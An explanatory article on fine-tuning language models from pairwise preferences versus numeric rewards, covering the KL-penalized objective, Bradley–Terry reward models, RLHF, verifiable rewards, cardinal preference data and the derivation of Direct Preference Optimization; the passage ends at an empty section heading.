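# Pairwise preferences and explicit rewards for fine-tuning language models

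## Two ways to tell a language model what is wanted

Pretraining teaches a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of documents. That alone does not make it answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may continue with more questions about capitals, since lists of such questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train the model further, which they call fine-tuning or post-training, and much of this work relies on judgments of the model's answers. A judgment can be a pairwise preference, which records which of two answers to the same prompt is better, or an explicit reward, which is a number for a single answer.

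Suppose a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prints two poems by one model that could serve as answers. One opens with "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The other, which the model wrote without having seen the rule, breaks it. An annotator who compares the poems records only that the first is better. An annotator who scores them might give 5 out of 5 and 2 out of 5, and a program that checks initial letters would return 1 and 0. All of these labels rank the poems in the same order, but only the scores show how much better the first one is, and that difference depends on the scale.

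Ratings and preferences do not always match. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from NVIDIA, annotators rated each of two answers on five-point scales, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. When the two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

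### The shared objective

Researchers call the model being tuned the policy. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over complete responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. Here the prompt is the situation, the whole response is a single action that ends the episode, and the reward is a number $r(x,y)$.

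Training on rewards rarely starts from the raw pretrained model. Developers first run supervised fine-tuning: they collect good answers, from people or from stronger models, and train the model to reproduce them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, counting only the tokens of the answer. A frozen copy of the result usually serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy starts as an identical copy and then moves away from it, at a price:

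$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. The second is the KL penalty, which is the coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over those same responses of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree exactly, and it grows as the policy shifts probability onto responses that are rare under the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

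*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study that tuned models to summarize Reddit posts, gives two reasons for penalizing departures from the reference model. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward was fitted to human judgments. The second reason matters less when the reward is, for example, a program that compares a final number with the right one, because such a program has no training data to stray from. Even then, the penalty helps preserve the reference model's ordinary fluent language, which the reward does not measure.

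The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{w(x,y)}{Z(x)},\qquad w(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}w(x,y')$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by an exponential factor that rises with the reward, which gives the weight $w(x,y)$. The weights no longer add up to one, so the formula divides each by their sum, $Z(x)$, called the partition function.

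The proof starts by dividing the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Adding and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ rearranges this into the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution above, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is the distribution above.

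Suppose the two goldfish poems are the only possible responses, the reference model gives the rule-keeping poem a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8, and their rewards are 1 and 0 respectively. With $\beta=1$, the exponential factor for the rule-keeping poem is about 2.72, which raises its weight from 0.2 to 0.54 while the other weight stays at 0.8. $Z$ is then 1.34, and the rule-keeping poem's probability becomes 0.40. With $\beta=0.25$, the factor is about 54.6 and the probability becomes 0.93. Doubling every reward would have the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward. A response that has probability zero under the reference model stays at zero for any finite reward.

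The formula is much older than language models. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts, it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, and control theorists derived optimal policies of this form in the 2000s. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a generalized Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ in place of the likelihood.

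We can't compute the formula directly for a real system, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes two ways around this problem. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by sampling responses and adjusting the policy step by step. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula so that $Z(x)$ cancels and we can train the policy directly on comparisons.

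### From comparisons to a reward

The objective needs a number, and a comparison does not supply one. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

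If two responses have equal rewards, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either one. With a reward difference of 1, the chance of preferring the higher-reward response is 73%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. The model treats each choice as a noisy measure of underlying quality and estimates the gap in quality from how consistently people choose one response.

A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden rewards. Developers typically take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts tokens, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the training loss is

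$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. If the reward model puts the preferred response 2 points ahead, the loss is about 0.13. If it puts that response 2 points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

Both formulas above contain only a difference of rewards. Add a constant $c$ to the reward of every response to one prompt, and

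$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+c\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

so every predicted preference stays as it was. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. The best policy does not change either: the extra factor $e^{c/\beta}$ multiplies each term in the numerator and also multiplies $Z(x)$, and it cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the Stanford paper that introduced DPO, prove both facts and treat rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent. One consequence is easy to overlook. Under this model, comparisons within prompts cannot establish that a score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of 3 on a tax question represent equally good answers.

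### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. Its best-known early description is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which explains how OpenAI used it, with a team of about 40 contractors, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers ran supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. To provide data for the reward model, the contractors then ranked four to nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. But when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same response appeared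 in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so they shifted the rewards to give the contractors' demonstrations an average score of 0.

The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm raised the probability of responses that scored higher than expected, in deliberately small steps. The researchers subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at each token. Developers can then collect comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the process, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models.

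Contractors preferred answers from the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also had contractors rate the quality of responses from 1 to 7 for evaluation, but they trained the reward model only on the rankings.

### Where explicit rewards come from

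The reward in this objective doesn't have to come from a model of human preferences. Before RLHF became common, researchers often used automatic text metrics. ROUGE, a common one for summaries, measures how many words and phrases an output shares with a text written by a person, and BLEU is a similar metric for translation. *RL4F* (2023), a later example, trains one model to write critiques of another model's output. On planning and summarization tasks, the reward for a critique is the ROUGE score of the revised output. ROUGE is fast to compute, which matters when training needs a score for every sample. However, Stiennon and colleagues found that people judged summaries better when the model was trained to increase a learned reward than when it was trained to increase ROUGE.

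Learned reward models remain the standard choice for qualities such as tone or helpfulness, which no simple program can measure. These models can be trained without comparisons. Wang and colleagues also train reward models by regression to predict the helpfulness score an annotator gave to a single response.

A program can check some answers. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known result, run code against tests, or confirm that each sentence of a poem starts with g. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Lambert traces to the Tülu 3 project in late 2024. Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models, used only about 10,000 prompts for this stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon applied the idea on a far larger scale in its reasoning model R1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* treats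 RLHF and RLVR as one problem in which only the source of $r$ differs.

Tasks like writing a medical explanation or a research summary are only partly checkable, because a good answer must meet several requirements but can take many forms. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, and have a language model grade the response against it. Developers can also use reactions from users. Many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response, and a developer can count these as 1 and 0 or train a reward model to predict them. User reactions can also be comparisons, as when ChatGPT shows two answers and the user picks the better one.

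### Three separate choices

Debates about "preferences versus rewards" tend to run together three decisions that a developer can make independently.

One distinction is between ordinal and cardinal feedback. Ordinal feedback ranks responses, and cardinal feedback also shows how far apart they are. A pass or fail from a test counts as cardinal here, though only barely, because it gives each response a number.

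Loss functions also differ. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two responses, while a pointwise loss treats each response separately. Cardinal feedback can be used with a pairwise loss. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, contains GPT-4's scores for four responses to each prompt, and developers commonly pair the top response with a lower-scoring one and discard the numbers. A pairwise loss can also reflect the size of the difference. Wang and colleagues multiply the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly annotators preferred the winner.

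The remaining decision is where the training responses come from. Offline training uses a fixed set, and online training samples new responses from the current policy. These terms can mislead because "offline" can also describe how feedback is collected. Stiennon and colleagues call their collection of human feedback offline because they sent comparisons to annotators in large batches, but they trained their policy online, on new summaries it generated itself.

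| Method | Feedback | Loss | Training responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, standard form | Ordinal | Pairwise | Offline |
| Online DPO | Ordinal | Pairwise | Online |
| RLHF, fitting the reward model | Ordinal | Pairwise | Offline |
| RLHF, tuning the policy | Cardinal, from the reward model | Pointwise | Online |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | Cardinal, pass or fail | Pointwise | Online |

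RLHF takes up two rows because it switches from preferences to rewards partway through. People rank responses, the reward model converts the rankings into numbers, and the policy trains only on those numbers.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey, divides the field differently. It sorts methods by their preference model, by how they keep the policy close to the reference model, and by whether their data are online or offline. This scheme works well for RLHF and DPO, which it places under Bradley–Terry, but less well for training on test results. The survey also places GRPO under Bradley–Terry. This reinforcement learning method compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, and it uses no preference model when the reward comes from a test.

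The grid also shows why results comparing DPO with RLHF are hard to interpret. Both methods can start from the same pairwise preferences, but switching from standard DPO to RLHF adds a separate reward model, replaces the policy's pairwise loss with a pointwise one, and moves training from old responses to new ones. If RLHF produces the better model, any of these changes could be the reason.

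## What a comparison records and what a score records

The kind of feedback limits what the other two choices can achieve, because no loss function can recover information that wasn't collected. A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this omission affects every method that learns from comparisons alone, including DPO and RLHF. They prove that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons of responses can always pick the most preferred model.

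### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns a developer who can rank whole models from best to worst. The ranking must be consistent in a few standard ways. For example, if model A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. If the ranking meets these conditions, every response to every prompt can be assigned a reward so that the better model is the one with the higher average reward, summed over prompts.

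The dataset can contain any number of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The algorithm must use them to choose one model from a feasible set, which consists of the models that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the reference model. According to the theorem, no algorithm picks the best feasible model for every possible ranking and every feasible set.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose the models answer everything identically except a cooking question and a tax question. Model 1 has the better cooking answer, and model 2 has the better tax answer. Now take two developers who agree on every comparison between responses but weigh the two questions differently. The numbers here are only for illustration:

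| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the better cooking answer (model 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Value of the better tax answer (model 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Preferred model | Model 1 | Model 2 |

Both developers would fill in the dataset identically, since a comparison keeps only the direction of each gain. An algorithm that receives the same dataset returns the same model, so it must be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons just adds more identical rows. (The two developers stand for two rankings that a single developer might hold. Disagreement between people is a separate problem.)

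Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one of them, a gain worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, gains worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two comparisons out of three, but model A is better overall by 99.6.

If some feasible model gave the best answer to all three prompts, comparisons would be enough to find it. But real training does seem to involve trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of those examples may have been mislabeled, in which case their loss should rise as the model improves.

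The theorem does not imply that developers need absolute scores. As shown earlier, adding a constant to every reward for one prompt makes no difference, so only the gaps in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. Comparisons do not record the size of those gaps on a scale common to all prompts, but an annotator could supply it by choosing between two responses and stating how much better the chosen one is.

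### When comparisons do reveal strength

The theorem assumes that each comparison shows for certain which response is better. Real annotators are inconsistent, and the Bradley–Terry model uses how often they choose each response to estimate how strongly they prefer it. If the two developers in the table were inconsistent in the way that model assumes, an algorithm could tell them apart from their data once they had judged each pair often enough.

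Whitfill and Slocum have two replies. One is that agreement shows how obvious a difference is, which can be quite different from how much it matters. Nearly everyone would prefer a text without a glaring spelling mistake to the same text with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry would assign the two improvements about the same size.

Their other, weaker reply is that preference datasets typically contain a single comparison of any two responses, so there is no frequency to observe. But a reward model can generalize from many similar pairs. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that standard RLHF depends entirely on such generalization to learn preference strength. Some datasets also have several labels per pair. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has three to five for most pairs, and MultiPref, a dataset described in *Diverging Preferences* (2024),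 has four. The objection about importance is harder to answer because it would hold even with unlimited labels.

The theorem also does not cover some ordinal questions. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes a method based on judging which of two preferences is stronger, where each preference comes from a comparison with its own prompt. The answer is still a choice between two options, but it contains information about relative strength across prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of preference strength determine rewards up to a linear transformation. They infer the rankings from signals such as response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. In simulations, their method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data.

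The wording of such a question matters. *Adaptive Margin RLHF* gets some of its labels from GPT-4.1, and its instructions to the model define a stronger preference as one where the chosen response is "clearly better." A corrected spelling mistake might meet that definition as easily as a corrected medical error, so a developer who wants to measure importance would have to ask about it explicitly.

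### Asking people to name a price

Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of preferences in money. Annotators chose the better of two responses and then stated the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one, which economists call their willingness to pay. A five-point rating scale doesn't guarantee that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. But five dollars are worth five times as much as one dollar, if we assume that a person's benefit from money grows in proportion to the amount.

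The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgments of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and from a set of conversations released by Anthropic. Five people made the judgments, some of them undergraduates and the others experienced freelance labelers. They reported that naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per example. For part of the data, they expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement instead of in dollars. The researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to put all five on a similar scale.

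The annotators stated amounts but did not pay them. The researchers cite findings in experimental economics that stated and paid amounts are not very different, but those findings may not apply to paying for a better paragraph from a chatbot. On a small set that several annotators labeled, their congruence was only about 67%. The theory also assumes a single preference, the developer's, whereas the data mix the preferences of five people.

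One example suggests that the data need cleaning. An annotator valued the better answer to a question about common data structures at 6.34, which the researchers present as a typical high amount. The worse answer reads "#NAME?", an error spreadsheets show when they misread a cell. The annotator was right to consider it useless, but the original response was probably different.

Whitfill and Slocum modified DPO to use the amounts. Their version, Cardinal DPO (CDPO), uses least squares to fit the gap between two responses' implicit rewards to the stated amount. On held-out examples, its squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. CDPO had the advantage of training on amounts, but that training would not have helped if the amounts had been pure noise.

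The first of their three experiments is the closest to the theorem. Labelers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to compare the models as wholes. They also gave both comparisons and amounts for the individual prompts. Over 401 trials, CDPO matched the labeler's choice of model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the rates were 91.7% for CDPO and 33.3% for DPO.

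Those last two figures add up to more than 100% because both methods count as correct when the labeler is indifferent. The percentages imply 12 such ties. Of the other 36 trials, CDPO got 32 right and DPO got 4. This is strong evidence that the amounts help when prompts conflict, although the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to inflate an effect. DPO also did notably well overall. With three win-or-lose labels, it in effect picks whichever model wins more prompts, which was usually the correct choice.

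The second experiment simulated preferences with a reward model instead of collecting them from people. CDPO received the exact difference in reward between two responses, while DPO received only its sign. Measured relative to the starting model, the mean reward of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was 50% higher after CDPO than after DPO. The CDPO model did better after 2,000 steps than the DPO model did after 14,000. The methods performed similarly on pairs with small differences in reward, and CDPO's advantage came from pairs with larger ones. These conditions were close to ideal for CDPO, because its labels contained no errors and DPO's labels never varied for a given pair, so DPO could not infer the strength of a preference from how often the labels disagreed.

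The third experiment repeated the training with real preferences from CardinalPrefs. The first five rows below show how often each model favored the preferred response on held-out pairs. The last row shows wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts where a language model judges the answers.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
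| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO does worse than DPO on style and better on the pairs that people or Claude considered important. But both methods perform poorly in absolute terms. They are close to chance over all pairs, and on Arena-Hard they lose more than nine times out of ten. The results are reported without error bars and depend heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, CDPO favored the preferred response in 65% of all pairs and DPO in 50%. With $\beta=0.25$, both fell to 34%, well below chance. It would take a larger run to establish how much the amounts help a real chatbot.

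### How reliable are the answers?

The amount a score records is useful only if people can give it with some consistency, and the usual argument for comparisons is that they can't. This argument goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who developed a method of comparative judgment in 1927. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) explains that the method assumes people are more reliable when comparing two items than when evaluating each one alone.

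Ratings can be erratic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset with a 100-point scale. One annotator gave identical exchanges of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the 683 pairs of similar items, but the rate for the median annotator was 56%. The overall rate could be lower because the annotators with the most pairs were also the most consistent.

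These data contain no repeated comparisons, so they can't show that comparing would have been steadier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this, in which participants chose between two answers and faced the same choice again in a later session. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Comparisons were therefore unstable too, especially when participants saw little difference between the answers, and this pattern gives Bradley–Terry some support.

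Changing the question can even reverse a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 finding that people may choose A over B yet put a higher number on B. The options in those experiments were gambles and the numbers were prices, so asking for amounts of money does not by itself prevent reversals. Annotators for CardinalPrefs picked the winner before naming an amount, which prevents outright reversals but does not make the amounts stable.

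To test comparisons against ratings fairly, the same people should judge the same items both ways. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 150 Chinese paintings and 15 experts, five for each of three categories. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and also compared paintings in pairs. Agreement among the experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, measured by Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

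Comparisons alone, however, could not place a landscape and a flower painting on the same scale, because the experts only compared paintings within a category. Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings with closely matching ratings as fixed points and let comparisons determine the order around them. Two ways of turning comparisons into scores then gave nearly identical results. Without the fixed points, the average difference between the two sets of scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 on the five-point scale. Similarly, comparing responses only within a prompt cannot place responses to different prompts on the same scale, which is the difficulty behind the impossibility theorem.

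In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied legal writing with 51 practicing lawyers and 30 tasks. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored the answers against an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The comparisons favored the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores (counting ties as half). The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

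The gap is larger in the pooled rankings, whose average correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. But each task had only three levels to rank, so swapping two neighboring levels cuts a perfect correlation to 0.5. The win rates therefore give a better sense of the gap.

The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. That would leave roughly 6 percentage points above chance, close to the rubrics' 4, although the rubric scores may also partly reflect length. Length is not always a bias, since a thorough legal analysis often needs more words. A weakness of the rubrics was that answers of different quality received the same points on about three-quarters of individual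 criteria.

Language models increasingly judge answers in place of people, and the format involves a trade-off for them too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that pairwise judging was more reliable than scoring against rubrics, but favored the answer shown first by an average of 8.6 percentage points. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), average scores for two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 on a 10-point scale. When the same models had to compare the answers, they still picked winners, but often picked differently on a repeat. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) adds that putting answers side by side can magnify small differences in tone or style, which is directly relevant to the medical example, where wins on style outweighed the important correction.

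### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study, suggests that ratings and comparisons often measure different things, reliability aside. It collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for 500 pairs of answers. When the ratings were converted into comparisons, 59% of the results conflicted with the direct comparisons.

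The conflict was milder than that figure suggests, because in 45% of all pairs one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs and the same winner in 27%. Annotators also disagreed with one another when they used the same format. A fourth annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, with partial credit for ties.

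Bansal and colleagues also found that each kind of feedback did better when the evaluation used the same kind, which makes later experiments harder to judge. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 answers by a small language model. When people compared the selected answers with a reference, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. The same concern applies to CDPO's lead on pairs weighted by willingness to pay, because CDPO was trained on willingness to pay.

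*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers a cleaner comparison because it has purpose-made ratings and preferences for the same answers. The two formats agree well, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. Agreement between annotators depends on the filtering. Wang and colleagues measured it with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The raw preferences scored 0.489. Keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs with widely spread labels raised this to 0.843, and removing pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. The helpfulness ratings scored 0.791, but the filtered preferences scored higher partly because the hardest cases had been removed.

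Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model must score the better of two answers higher:

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, direction only | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

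Ratings beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points, and adding how strongly annotators preferred an answer to the comparisons closed most of that gap. The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Combining the formats worked best, which fits their earlier finding that annotators often prefer one of two equally rated answers.

RewardBench tests only whether a reward model correctly orders two answers to the same prompt, so it can't detect the problem the impossibility theorem describes. A reward model could get every pair right and still score a spelling correction as highly as a medical one. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, whereas the best Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and have meaning only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

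When Wang and colleagues trained policies on the preferences with DPO, weighting each preference by its strength made almost no difference. Ordinary DPO scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard and the weighted version scored 52.9, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

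## Training directly on pairs: DPO and its relatives

Standard DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs with a single loss, without fitting a separate reward model. It still optimizes the KL-penalized objective behind RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from that objective in a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the loss

The exact solution given earlier turns a reward into the best policy for that reward. We can solve the same equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

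$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term takes little compute. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, so one pass over a finished response gives the log-probability of the whole response. The second term remains intractable because it contains $Z(x)$.

The Bradley–Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards. If $\hat r(x,y)$ stands for the first term, that difference is

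$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)+\underbrace{\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z(x)}_{=\,0}$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels like any other constant added to that prompt's rewards.

The last step replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights), and inserts the difference into the loss for reward models:

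$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is called the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Each pair requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model.

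Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, then for any reward function, exactly one policy has an implicit reward equal to it, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof allows the policy to be any probability distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them. The derivation also assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that when people's preferences do not fit that model, a bigger network cannot remove the resulting error.

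### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, so the bracketed term makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ weights each pair's update. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the rejected response's implicit reward is later higher by 2, the weight is 0.88, and if the preferred response's is higher by 2, the weight is 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

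This weight matters because a log-probability has no lower limit. Without the weight, training can always reduce the loss by making the rejected response even less likely. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with no such weight. On summarization, the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row.

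"Wrong order" here refers to the implicit reward, which measures change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 50%, and training changes these to 4% and 40%. The ratio of preferred to rejected has risen fivefold, so the pair counts as correctly ordered, even though the policy is still ten times as likely to write the rejected response.

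Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the share of pairs whose ratio moved in the right direction. They show that if the DPO loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any predictor could reach, this accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of its maximum. The bound is loose, since an excess loss of 0.02 still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points, and it does not cover the quality of what the policy writes.

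### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labeled the pairs, so the researchers could plot each method's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It outperformed PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward.

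That last result is mainly evidence about optimization. Both methods had the same objective and PPO had the correct reward, so a perfect PPO run could not have done worse than DPO. The experiment showed that DPO, with little tuning, came closer to the optimum than these implementations of PPO.

GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. PPO's performance fell much more than DPO's at higher temperatures. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of about 270 direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

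The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B base model. As a stand-in, they sampled 128 responses from a supervised model and kept the one a learned reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better with a fraction of the computation per answer, but this is weak evidence of how it would compare with well-executed RLHF.

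GPT-4 was a serviceable judge of the summaries. On the DPO comparison, it agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%). But it also made some odd choices, such as when it judged answers to "what is 7 plus 2" and chose the dataset's answer, 11, over a rambling response from the DPO model that included the right number.

### From preferences to probabilities

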